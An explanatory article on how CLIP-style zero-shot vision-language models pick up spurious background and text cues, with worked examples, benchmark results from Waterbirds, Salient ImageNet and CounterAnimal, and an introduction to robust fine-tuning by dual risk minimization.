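# Spurious cues in zero-shot vision-language models, and robust fine-tuning by dual risk minimization

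## How a zero-shot vision-language model classifies an image

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes both images and text as input. Some of these models write text, such as answers to questions about a photograph. Others only score how well an image and a text match, and these can be used to classify images. The user writes one short text per class, the model scores the image against each text, and the class with the best score is the prediction. This is called zero-shot classification because nobody has to collect labelled examples of the classes first. The best-known model for it is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021.

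A zero-shot classifier sometimes matches a text to the background, the texture or the printed words in a picture instead of the object. Fine-tuning, or further training on labelled images of the task, raises accuracy on images like those in the training set but can lower it on images from other places, years or cameras. Robust fine-tuning methods try to keep the gain and avoid the loss. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Risk Minimization*, proposed one that trains the model to perform well both on average and in the least favourable conditions. Robustness here means robustness to natural changes in the data, not to adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes that an attacker computes to fool a model.

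### Learning from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each word or phrase.

The model has two encoders, one for images and one for text, each of which turns its input into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Radford and colleagues tried both convolutional networks and Vision Transformers as the image encoder, and the work on robust fine-tuning mostly uses the transformers. A Vision Transformer cuts the image into square patches (16 by 16 pixels, for example), turns each patch into a vector, and passes the sequence through layers that update each vector with information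 from the others (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). The vector for a patch of ski can therefore carry information about the snow around it. The text encoder is also a transformer and works on pieces of words. A learned linear map then brings both encoders' outputs to the same number of dimensions, and the model scales every embedding to length one.

The *affinity* of an image embedding and a text embedding is their inner product. If both embeddings have length one, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it lies between −1 and 1.

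Contrastive pre-training adjusts both encoders so that matching pairs have high affinity and mismatched pairs low affinity. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ image-text pairs and computes all $N \times N$ affinities. Only $N$ of these belong to pairs that really occurred together. The only supervision, as the book *Generative Models* (2026) notes, is this matter of which image came with which text. Writing $A(x_i, t_j)$ for the affinity of image $i$ and text $j$, the image half of the loss is

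$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(A(x_i,t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(A(x_i,t_j)/\tau)}.$$

The loss is small when each image has a much higher affinity with its own text than with the other $N-1$ texts in the batch. The text half compares each text with all $N$ images in the same way, and the training loss is the average of the two halves. The number $\tau$ is the temperature, which will be important below.

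Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict captions word by word. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet (a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes) three times more slowly than a simple model that predicted the words of a caption without regard to their order. Replacing word prediction with the contrastive loss in the simple model made learning another four times more efficient. Predicting the exact wording of a caption is hard, and much of that wording has little to do with what the picture shows.

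The loss allows spurious cues because it rewards any visual feature that helps pair an image with its text. If texts that mention skis mostly accompany snowy pictures, snow helps with the pairing, and the formula has no term that distinguishes the skis from the snow.

Later models of the same type keep the two encoders but change details such as the training loss. SigLIP replaces the softmax above with a sigmoid loss, which makes training less dependent on the other pairs in the batch, according to *Improving Visual Recommendation on E-commerce Platforms Using Vision-Language Models* (2025). *SigLIP 2* (2025) introduced its successor, which adds further training objectives and active data selection, and is better at zero-shot classification.

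### From affinities to probabilities

CLIP trained with batches of 32,768 pairs. Radford and colleagues point out that each training step therefore resembles a classification task with 32,768 classes, one example of each, and a text to define every class. Zero-shot classification repeats that operation with texts that the user supplies. For an image $x$ and a set of classes $\mathcal{Y}$, with one text $t_y$ for each class $y$, the probability of class $y$ is

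$$\hat p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_y/\tau}}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{Y}} e^{s_k/\tau}}, \qquad s_k = A_\theta(x,t_k) = f_\phi(x)^\top g_\psi(t_k).$$

Here $s_k$ is the affinity of the image with the text for class $k$, $f_\phi$ is the image encoder, $g_\psi$ is the text encoder, and $\theta$ is the weights of both. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The text embeddings do not depend on the image, so the user computes them once and reuses them as the weights of an ordinary linear classifier. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) starts from the same formula and calls the text embeddings class prototypes.

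The texts usually follow a template such as "an image of a [class name]", and a text of this sort is called a *default prompt*. A bare class name works less well, partly because it can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for the construction crane and the bird. Captions on the internet are also seldom a single word, so a bare class name is unlike the texts in the training data. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare label, and that averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5 points.

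Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a ladder lying on grass has affinities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.24 with the default prompts for *ladder*, *skis* and *surfboard*. A second photograph shows the same ladder on snow, which raises the affinity with the *skis* prompt by 0.03 and leaves the others unchanged.

| Class | Affinity, grass | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 0.01 | Affinity, snow | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 0.01 |
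|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ladder | 0.30 | 34.2% | 87.9% | 0.30 | 33.9% | 26.9% |
| skis | 0.28 | 33.5% | 11.9% | 0.31 | 34.2% | 73.1% |
| surfboard | 0.24 | 32.2% | 0.2% | 0.24 | 31.9% | 0.1% |

At a temperature of 1 the snow hardly moves the probabilities. At 0.01 the probability of *skis* goes from 12 to 73 percent. The reason is easiest to see in the ratio of two class probabilities, from which the denominator drops out:

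$$\frac{\hat p_\theta(a \mid x)}{\hat p_\theta(b \mid x)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{A_\theta(x,t_a)-A_\theta(x,t_b)}{\tau}\right).$$

With $\tau = 0.01$, every hundredth of affinity multiplies the odds by $e \approx 2.7$, and three hundredths multiply them by about 20.

CLIP uses the low temperature. Radford and colleagues had the model learn it during training, starting from 0.07 and limiting it so that the affinities were never multiplied by more than 100. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) gives the learned value as 0.01. CLIP needs a low value because its affinities occupy a narrow range. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) puts typical values at about 0.3 for matching pairs and 0.1 for non-matching pairs. At a temperature of 1, that difference would leave the classes almost equally probable. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023)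 shows that the top class gets all the probability as the temperature approaches zero, and that the probability spreads evenly across the classes as the temperature becomes very high.

Temperature never changes the order of the classes for a given image. In the table, the snow makes *skis* the top class at both temperatures, because 0.31 is more than 0.30. A user who wants only the predicted class can ignore $\tau$. It matters when someone uses the probabilities themselves, for instance as training targets, as dual risk minimization does.

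Zero-shot accuracy depends heavily on the task. The best CLIP model reached 76.2 percent on ImageNet, about the same as ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. Radford and colleagues found CLIP weak at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours and counting objects. Newer models are uneven too. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that FG-CLIP, a CLIP-style model, reached 90.5 percent on breeds of cats and dogs but 24.4 percent on types of aircraft.

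### Core and non-core features

In the ladder example the snow did harm, but a background can also help. The literature on robust fine-tuning describes both cases with a simple model of where images and labels come from. In the version of Li and colleagues,

$$X \leftarrow h_X(X_c, X_n, \varepsilon), \qquad Y \leftarrow h_Y(X_c).$$

$X$ is the image, $Y$ is the correct label, $X_c$ is the set of *core features* that define the class, $X_n$ is the set of *non-core features*, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The arrows show that both kinds of feature and the noise produce the image, while the label depends only on the core features. For skis, the core features are a pair of long, narrow boards with upturned tips and bindings in the middle. Snow, mountains and people in padded jackets are non-core, since a pair of skis in a cellar would have the same label.

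Non-core features can still carry information about the label, because $X_c$ and $X_n$ may be correlated. For example, skis and snow appear together because people take skis to places with snow. The model allows for such correlations, whether one kind of feature influences the other or a hidden cause influences both. It assumes that the functions $h_X$ and $h_Y$ and the noise distribution are the same in every dataset, but how often skis and snow occur together may change between datasets.

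When a classifier has to decide whether a photograph contains skis, snow in the background can help or mislead it. In a photograph of a distant figure knee-deep in powder on a slope, the skis' core features are barely visible. The snow is then good evidence that the figure is on skis, and a classifier that ignored it would do worse. In a photograph of skis on a shop wall, the core features are in plain view and are enough to identify the skis. A classifier that still gives weight to the background may miss them because there is no snow. It may also report skis in a snowy field that has none.

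A *spurious cue*, or shortcut, is a non-core feature that predicts the class in some data and misleads in other data. Papers differ on which features count as spurious. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines core features as those that are always part of the object, and spurious features as everything else that tends to occur with it. By this definition, snow would be spurious even on the ski slope. Crowd workers applied the distinction by looking at highlighted regions of images and judging whether each belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background.

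Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, separate background features that help identify the subject of an image from those that don't. Their main example is the camera trap, a fixed camera that photographs passing animals. The number of trees behind an animal is unrelated to its species, but knowing whether the camera is in savanna or rainforest helps identify the animal, even at new sites, because wild African elephants do not live in Guatemala. The habitat also becomes necessary evidence when the animal is blurred or half hidden. On this view, a method that removes all background information discards something useful. The finer distinction seems the better guide because it depends on whether a cue keeps working in new places. It is also harder to apply, because a single image does not reveal which of its background features will keep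 working.

### Domains, shifts and two kinds of risk

To say when a cue stops working, one needs a term for "a collection of pictures of a certain kind". Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, define a *domain* $d$ as a fixed distribution $P_d$ of inputs and labels. Depending on the task, a domain may be one camera, one hospital, or one region in one year. Training data and test data are mixtures of domains with weights $q_d$:

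$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{test}} P_d .$$

A *distribution shift* is a change in the weights between training and test. Test data are *in-distribution* (ID) if $q^{\text{test}} = q^{\text{train}}$ and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if $q^{\text{test}} \neq q^{\text{train}}$. The change can be complete, as when every test picture comes from a camera not used in training, or partial, as when a kind of picture that was rare in training becomes common.

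People fine-tune zero-shot models because they otherwise perform too poorly on specialised tasks to be useful. The smallest CLIP model that Li and colleagues used named the right land use in 20.4 percent of ID test satellite photographs. Full fine-tuning, which updates all weights of the image encoder and a new classification layer, raised this to 68.5 percent. On camera-trap pictures, the ID score, an average over species on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 8.7 to 48.1.

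Fine-tuning needs a quantity to minimise, and the usual one is the average loss on the training examples. With $n$ labelled images, this *empirical risk* is

$$\hat R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log \hat p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Each term is near zero when the model gives the correct class a probability near one, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training to minimise the sum is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). Let $R_d(\theta)$ be the expected value of the same loss in domain $d$. The *worst-case risk* is then the loss in the least favourable domain of a set $\mathcal{D}$,

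$$R_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}} R_d(\theta),$$

and *worst-case risk minimization* (WRM) is training to make this maximum small. Much depends on the choice of $\mathcal{D}$. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, take the maximum over groups within the training data, which anyone can estimate if each training example carries a group label. Li and colleagues take it over all possible domains of the task, including those from which nobody has pictures, and that maximum is beyond direct calculation.

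Minimising the two risks can lead to different models. In an invented example, 95 percent of the training pictures come from ski resorts and 5 percent from shops. Model A relies on snow and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 in every resort picture and 0.10 in every shop picture. Model B relies on the shape of the skis and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.80 in every picture. A has a loss of 0.05 on resort pictures and 2.30 on shop pictures, with a training average of 0.16, while B has a loss of 0.22 on both. ERM therefore selects A, which has the lower average loss, and WRM selects B, which has the lower worst-domain loss. A remains better on average if later pictures come in the same mixture, but B is better if more than about 8 percent of them come from shops.

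Adding more training images of the same kind does not determine which of the two to use. Gao and colleagues show why by analyzing a linear model. When the training data come from a small, fixed number of domains, some background details correlate with the label by chance, and more examples from those domains do not remove the correlation. An in-distribution (ID) test set does not reveal it either, because it comes from the same domains.

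## How background, text and other cues enter zero-shot predictions

A zero-shot classifier has no training set for its task, so its spurious cues come from pre-training. Captions name an object but omit its usual setting, while the image encoder puts both into one embedding. Pre-training therefore moves the text embedding of the class name toward images with that setting. The affinity between an image and the class name then rises whenever the setting is in view, whether or not the object is present.

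### From captions to scores

Photo captions tend to name the subject and leave out its surroundings. *SAGE* (2025) gives the example of a picture of a bird with land behind it, captioned "a photo of a landbird". As with skis and snow, a CLIP model can learn to associate land with both the pictures and the captions of landbirds, even though no caption mentions the land in the background. *SAGE* calls this multimodal spurious bias.

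The second step depends on how CLIP summarises a picture. In its Vision Transformer versions, an extra vector called the class token collects information from the image patches as it passes through the layers with them. Its final state becomes the image embedding. The loss compares only this vector with the caption, so it doesn't require the model to keep track of where the object was. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues, 2022) compared the vector at each location in a picture with the class texts. In a photograph of a bird, CLIP's best match was "bird" everywhere, including the background.

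They also trained models that differed only in how they combined the locations. One used a class token, and another took the maximum over all locations in each dimension of the embedding. The class-token model was slightly better at naming ImageNet pictures, at 46.0 percent against 42.3 percent. When the models had to mark where each object was, the overlap with the correct regions was 4.0 percent for the class-token model and 50.8 percent for the maximum model. A model can thus learn to name objects well with very little information about where they are.

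The third step takes place in the text encoder. Let $L_j$ be the term for text $t_j$ in the text half of the contrastive loss. Leaving aside the scaling of embeddings to length one, the direction that lowers this term fastest is

$$-\frac{\partial L_j}{\partial g(t_j)} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(f(x_j) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, f(x_i)\Big), \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(A(x_i,t_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(A(x_k,t_j)/\tau)}.$$

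Training therefore moves a text embedding toward its own image and away from a weighted average of all images in the batch. If the picture of skis shows snow and most of the others do not, the difference in brackets contains snow. Over thousands of captions, this moves the embedding of "skis" close to snowy pictures in general. Other snowy pictures in the batch, such as those of huskies or snowmen, counteract this because they match the text fairly well, so they get large weights and the formula subtracts their snow.

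Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, looked for the texts closest to the pictures of a class. They asked Mistral-7B, a language model, 25 questions about each class and trained it by reinforcement learning. The reward for each description was its average similarity to the pictures of its class, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. ChatGPT then sorted the descriptions by whether they said anything informative about the class and, if so, whether any of that concerned its appearance.

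For CLIP and a collection of flower species, 45 percent of the descriptions contained no useful information. Of the rest, 64 percent gave facts such as the flower's native region and said nothing about its appearance. One, for example, calls the Lenten rose a perennial plant native to Europe. CLIP's accuracy on flowers rose from 63.3 percent with the 80 standard templates to 73.7 percent with the full set of descriptions as prompts. The non-visual descriptions alone reached 73.5 percent, and the visual ones alone reached 66.9 percent.

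Much of the gain on flowers may come from the wording of the descriptions rather than the habitat information in them, because the uninformative descriptions alone reached 72.2 percent. A phrase like "native to Europe" also does not name anything visible in the background. On bird species, by contrast, CLIP did better with visual descriptions (53.4 percent) than with non-visual ones (50.4 percent). Esfandiarpoor and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the descriptions, because reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings, and ChatGPT's sorting agreed with their own in only 86 to 88 percent of the cases they checked. The study is good evidence that CLIP places pictures of a class close to texts that do not describe its appearance, but it does not measure how strongly CLIP associates a class name with a particular background.

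In the fourth step these associations become part of the score. Suppose that an image embedding is roughly the sum of a part $o$ for the object, a part $s$ for the setting and a remainder $r$. The lead of class $a$ over class $b$ is then

$$A(x,t_a)-A(x,t_b) \approx (o+s+r)^\top\big(g(t_a)-g(t_b)\big),$$

and the setting contributes $s^\top(g(t_a)-g(t_b))$. A setting that is equally close to both class texts contributes nothing. In the example of the ladder on snow, it contributed 0.03 to the lead of *skis* over *ladder*, which was enough to change the prediction.

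*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports that pictures containing only context, without the object, still scored for ImageNet classes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) averaged CLIP's predictions over pictures with the same type of background. For pictures with railway tracks, the averaged predictions strongly favoured *locomotive* and *bullet train*, even when the object in the picture had nothing to do with trains. This is probably because tracks and trains often appear together in the training data, but OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, so outsiders cannot count how often they do.

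### Marks planted on chest X-rays

Researchers can get around the missing data by training a model on images in which they have planted the cue. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (Palepu and Beam, 2022) did this with chest X-rays and their radiology reports. Palepu and Beam assigned a symbol to each of five conditions, such as an enlarged heart, and stamped symbols on 90 percent of the training images. The symbols matched the patient's conditions in nine out of ten stamped images and stood for the conditions the patient did not have in the rest.

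They trained two models on these images. One was an ordinary supervised network that learned to predict the five labels. The other had a CLIP-like design and learned to match images with reports. For zero-shot classification with the second model, they averaged the text embeddings of 50 reports per condition and compared each image with the averages. They then fine-tuned both models on unmarked images from another X-ray collection, using 1 percent of its training data.

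The test images came in three versions: unmarked, correctly marked, and misleadingly marked, where a condition's symbol appeared on exactly the patients who did not have it. The scores below are areas under the curve (AUC), averaged over the five conditions. An AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means the model almost always ranks the patient without the condition higher.

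| Model, trained on marked images | Unmarked | Correct marks | Misleading marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| CLIP-like, zero-shot | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Supervised, then fine-tuned | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| CLIP-like, then fine-tuned | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

The reports never mention the symbols, since the experimenters added them later. The CLIP-like model still learned to use them, because a symbol for an enlarged heart helps it match an image with a report that describes one. The same kind of model trained on unmarked images scored 0.737 on the misleading test set, so the planted symbols caused the fall to 0.165. This is direct evidence for the first step of the route, in which a model learns a cue that is absent from the text because the cue is associated with something the text describes.

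The comparison with the supervised network is less favourable to zero-shot classification than the paper's title suggests. Before fine-tuning, both models failed on images with misleading marks. Training on text helped mainly after fine-tuning, when the CLIP-like model recovered to 0.648 and the supervised one stayed near zero. That is still well below the 0.819 that a CLIP-like model reached when trained and fine-tuned on unmarked images. Palepu and Beam suggest that training on reports, which are more detailed than five yes-or-no labels, ties the image features less tightly to the marks.

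The size of these effects depends heavily on the experiment's design. Palepu and Beam acknowledge that the planted association was probably stronger than any in a typical dataset. They also trained their model with batches of 32 pairs, a thousandth of CLIP's batch size, so training compared each report with few images other than its own. A real hospital mark might have a much smaller effect on a model trained at full scale.

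### Birds on the wrong background

Researchers can alter the test pictures even for a model like OpenAI's, whose training data outsiders cannot change. The most widely used set of altered pictures is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues built for their work on worst-case training over groups. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto photographs of water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds, such as sparrows and woodpeckers. In the training set, 95 percent of the birds are on the matching background. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on water and land.

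A zero-shot classifier does not use the dataset's training set. Ranasinghe and colleagues ran OpenAI's CLIP on the test pictures, along with two models they had trained on 12 million image-text pairs. One was an ordinary CLIP. The other, CLIPpy, takes the maximum over locations, as described above, and starts from pretrained encoders. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water |
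|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 88.3 | 70.1 | 99.1 | 90.5 |
| CLIP, 12 million pairs | 80.2 | 48.1 | 71.7 | 38.8 |
| CLIPpy, 12 million pairs | 76.9 | 74.9 | 84.1 | 80.0 |

OpenAI's CLIP misclassified 11.7 percent of waterbirds shown on water backgrounds and 29.9 percent of those shown on land. For landbirds, the error rate rose by fewer percentage points, from 0.9 percent on land to 9.5 percent on water, but this was about a tenfold increase.

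The gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds is good evidence that the background itself affects the score. The hard edges and inconsistent light of pasted pictures can't easily explain the gap, because the birds on matching backgrounds are pasted too. Forest clutter can't explain it either, because landbirds did better in front of forest than in front of water.

The size of the gap also depends on the procedure, the prompts and the bird categories, so the figures of 88.3 and 70.1 percent are not constants of the model. Ranasinghe and colleagues departed from the standard zero-shot procedure by scoring each image location separately, ignoring those the model labelled as background, and basing the prediction on the rest. They used species names as prompts and report that the results varied substantially with the choice of prompts. The categories are also a little odd, because five kingfisher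 species count as landbirds even though a lake is a reasonable background for them.

The test also makes mismatches far more common than they are in nature. If 95 percent of waterbirds appeared on water and 5 percent on land, the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP on waterbirds would be 87.4 percent, less than a point below its accuracy on water alone. The background would still greatly reduce accuracy on the few waterbirds on land. CounterAnimal avoids the pasting by using real animal photographs sorted by background, so it gives a better idea of the problem in practice.

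CLIPpy's small gaps, of 2 to 4 points, are consistent with the idea that a single embedding without location information lets the background affect predictions. They do not prove it, because CLIPpy differs from ordinary CLIP in its starting weights as well as its pooling. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) tested the idea more directly by editing the embeddings and leaving the model unchanged. It split CLIP's embeddings of the Waterbirds pictures into 50 learned parts, used text descriptions to find the parts that represented the background, and rebuilt the embeddings without them. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background improved by 22.6 percent. The sum of an object part and a background part is therefore a fair approximation of these embeddings.

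### Noise inside and outside the object

Waterbirds covers only one pair of classes. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the Salient ImageNet dataset from 232 classes to 1,000 to measure reliance on non-core regions across all of ImageNet. For each class, the five features with the most influence on a trained network's predictions were selected. Crowd workers judged highlighted regions, as in the original dataset, and classed 4,370 of the 5,000 features as core and 630 as spurious. Of the 1,000 classes, 357 had at least one spurious feature. Whether a feature is core or spurious can depend on the class. One that seems to respond to mountains is core for *valley* and *volcano* but spurious for *ski* and *marmot*.

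The highlighted regions serve as masks. Singla and colleagues added random noise to the pixels outside the core region and measured the accuracy, which they call core accuracy because only the core is still clean. Then they put the noise on the core region instead and measured what they call spurious accuracy. Some models tolerate noise anywhere, so the plain difference between the two is hard to compare across models. They therefore divide it by the largest difference possible at the same average accuracy. With $\bar a$ as the mean of the two accuracies, relative core sensitivity is

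$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{core}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{spurious}}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}.$$

At an RCS of 0, noise does equal harm in both places. Higher values mean that noise on the core does more harm.

| Model | No noise | Noise outside core | Noise on core | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Vision Transformer B/16 | 76.6% | 69.3% | 58.9% | 0.14 |
| Supervised Vision Transformer B/16 | 88.7% | 83.5% | 71.5% | 0.27 |
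| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 68.7% | 55.9% | 31.2% | 0.28 |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |

The two CLIP transformers had the lowest RCS of all 42 models tested. Singla and colleagues conjecture that the text side of CLIP adds another source of spurious cues. Architecture also matters, since the CLIP ResNet-50 had twice the RCS of the CLIP transformer, and transformers scored lower than convolutional networks among the other models too.

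The comparison with supervised models has a weakness. The training and test parts of the extended dataset add up to 1,281,167 pictures, exactly the size of ImageNet's training set. The supervised models had therefore already been trained on the test pictures, while CLIP had not been trained on ImageNet's labels. This familiarity may have made the pictures easier for the supervised models to recognise through noise. The comparison between the two CLIP models does not have this problem.

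Noise over the core degrades the object without removing it, so the 58.9 percent is not the share of pictures that CLIP can classify from background alone. One supervised transformer lost less than 4 points when the noise covered the core, which would hardly be possible if the object had become unrecognisable. The 7.3 points that CLIP lost to noise outside the core are easier to interpret, although they combine two effects. Noise can destroy useful context, and it can also lower accuracy because noisy pictures are unlike the model's training data.

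Context is sometimes useful. Singla and colleagues describe a photograph in which the flame makes it possible to identify a matchstick that is mostly outside the frame. In another photograph, a cloudy sky led a network to mistake a fireboat for an airship. In a supervised ResNet-50, they found 84 classes where spurious features appeared to cause false predictions of the class and 17 where these features helped to correct them. They did not repeat this count for CLIP.

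### Failures in ordinary photographs

Tests that use noise or pasting start from a cue that the experimenter already suspects. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) instead searched unaltered ImageNet photographs for cues that nobody had specified. They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites CLIP's internal vector for a picture as a sum of a few components chosen from 30,000. Many components correspond to something recognisable, such as a watermark or a car logo.

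The next task was to find out how much each component contributes to a score. If $y$ is the affinity of the picture with a class text and $a_j$ is the strength of component $j$, its contribution is approximately

$$R_j \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j},$$

which estimates how far $y$ would fall if component $j$ were absent. Dreyer and colleagues checked the estimates by deleting the components with the largest contributions, and the affinity fell much faster than it did with deletions in random order.

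For each class they recorded the usual contribution of every component in about 200 correct pictures. They then took pictures of other things that nevertheless had a high affinity with the class text, and flagged any component that contributed at least three standard deviations more than usual. After inspecting the flagged components by hand, they had more than 220 failure cases:

| Kind of failure | Cases | Example or description |
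|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | 76 | *crane* matches both the bird and the machine |
| Compound nouns | 78 | *Egyptian cat* matches pictures related to only one of its words |
| Writing in the image | 21 | printed words match the class text |
| Visual co-occurrence | 57 | something that often accompanies the class matches its text |

The first two kinds come from the ambiguity of short class names, and only the last two are cues in the picture that stand in for the object. The counts depend on which cases the search could detect, and the co-occurrence test also used 50 artefacts that an earlier study had found in ImageNet, so the counts are not estimates of how often each failure occurs.

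Dreyer and colleagues then tested how well a model could separate true pictures of a class from the misleading ones. They compared classification by text with a linear classifier, which learns a weight for each dimension of the same image embeddings from labelled examples. Classification by text did better when the misleading cue was visual co-occurrence, but considerably worse when it was an ambiguous word or writing in the image. A plausible reason is that a linear classifier learns from one dataset and picks up that dataset's correlations, while a text embedding reflects captions from across the internet. The contrast may be exaggerated, since the search targeted pictures that classification by text gets wrong.

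Better prompts helped with some failures. Longer class names (ImageNet's own lists of synonyms) together with templates raised the AUC for separating true from misleading pictures by 0.151 for ambiguous words and by 0.117 for writing in the image. For visual co-occurrence, the AUC changed by −0.005, with a standard error of 0.012. This makes sense if the setting is part of both embeddings, because a synonym for *skis* is likely to be as close to snow as the original word. The result does not rule out that descriptions of an object's visible features, rather than synonyms, would do better.

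Text in an image affects the score more directly than background does. Captions often repeat words that are legible in the picture, so reading those words helps a model match images with captions. Dreyer and colleagues think that longer prompts weaken this cue because a printed word then matches a smaller part of the prompt. The link may be even closer for SigLIP because, as Esfandiarpoor and colleagues note, software read many of its training texts off the images. They found that SigLIP's best-matching descriptions often resembled website instructions or photo credits. Adding "Click to enlarge." to the prompt raised SigLIP's accuracy on dog breeds from 77.2 to 78.2 percent but did not improve CLIP's.

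The linear classifier's greater sensitivity to co-occurrence matters in practice because people often train one on CLIP embeddings for a specialised task. Dreyer and colleagues trained one on embeddings from a CLIP model for skin lesions, to distinguish melanoma from other lesions. A red tint made the classifier less likely to predict melanoma. When they made the test pictures redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5 to 59.9 percent, and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1 to 82.8 percent. They then trained a second classifier on embeddings randomly shifted along the direction for redness. With that classifier, the same tint lowered accuracy on melanomas by about 5 points instead of 21.

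## How much zero-shot error comes from background cues

Backgrounds clearly cause some of CLIP's errors on ordinary photographs, but researchers disagree about how many. The disagreement is mainly about CounterAnimal, a set of wildlife photographs that Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) sorted by background in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. Every CLIP model they tested did much worse on one half of the set than on the other, and they attribute the difference to the backgrounds. Later studies suggest that the photographs in the lower-scoring half are also harder for other reasons.

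### Photographs sorted by where CLIP fails

Researchers had usually tested CLIP's robustness on variants of ImageNet, and it did well on them. Wang and colleagues object that these variants target the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet, whereas CLIP learned from web data, which may contain other shortcuts. They therefore built a test around CLIP's own errors.

They chose animals that are also ImageNet classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They removed photographs with wrong labels or damaged pixels, and those in which the animal was largely hidden or did not fill most of the frame. They labelled each background by hand with one of 14 words, such as *water*, *snow* or *road*, then ran a CLIP model on the photographs with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers. They kept an animal only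 if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal they kept, photographs with the background where the model was most accurate became the easy group, and those with the background where it was least accurate became the hard group.

This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model used for sorting recognised 97.6 percent of polar bears on snow and 70.9 percent on grass. It recognised 87.8 percent of vultures against the sky and 41.8 percent in trees.

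The photographs were sorted into the two groups by CLIP's accuracy, not by how often an animal appears in a place. Later papers often call the groups *common* and *counter*. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses the photographs to test methods of editing image embeddings, describes the easy group as animals in their typical habitat. That description fits the polar bear, but not scorpions, which are easy indoors and hard outdoors, or centipedes, which are easy indoors and hard on grass. Sorting by accuracy also captures the effect of anything else that changes with the background. A vulture against the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while a vulture in a tree is perched and may be partly behind branches.

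The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models, averaged over the 45 animals. LAION-400M and LAION-2B are public collections of image-text pairs from the web, and DataComp-1B is a more strictly filtered one.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used for sorting) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
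| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

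The model used for sorting has the largest drop because the sorting maximised the difference for that model. The drops for the other models are a fairer measure, and they are still large, so the cause of the difficulty is not specific to one CLIP model.

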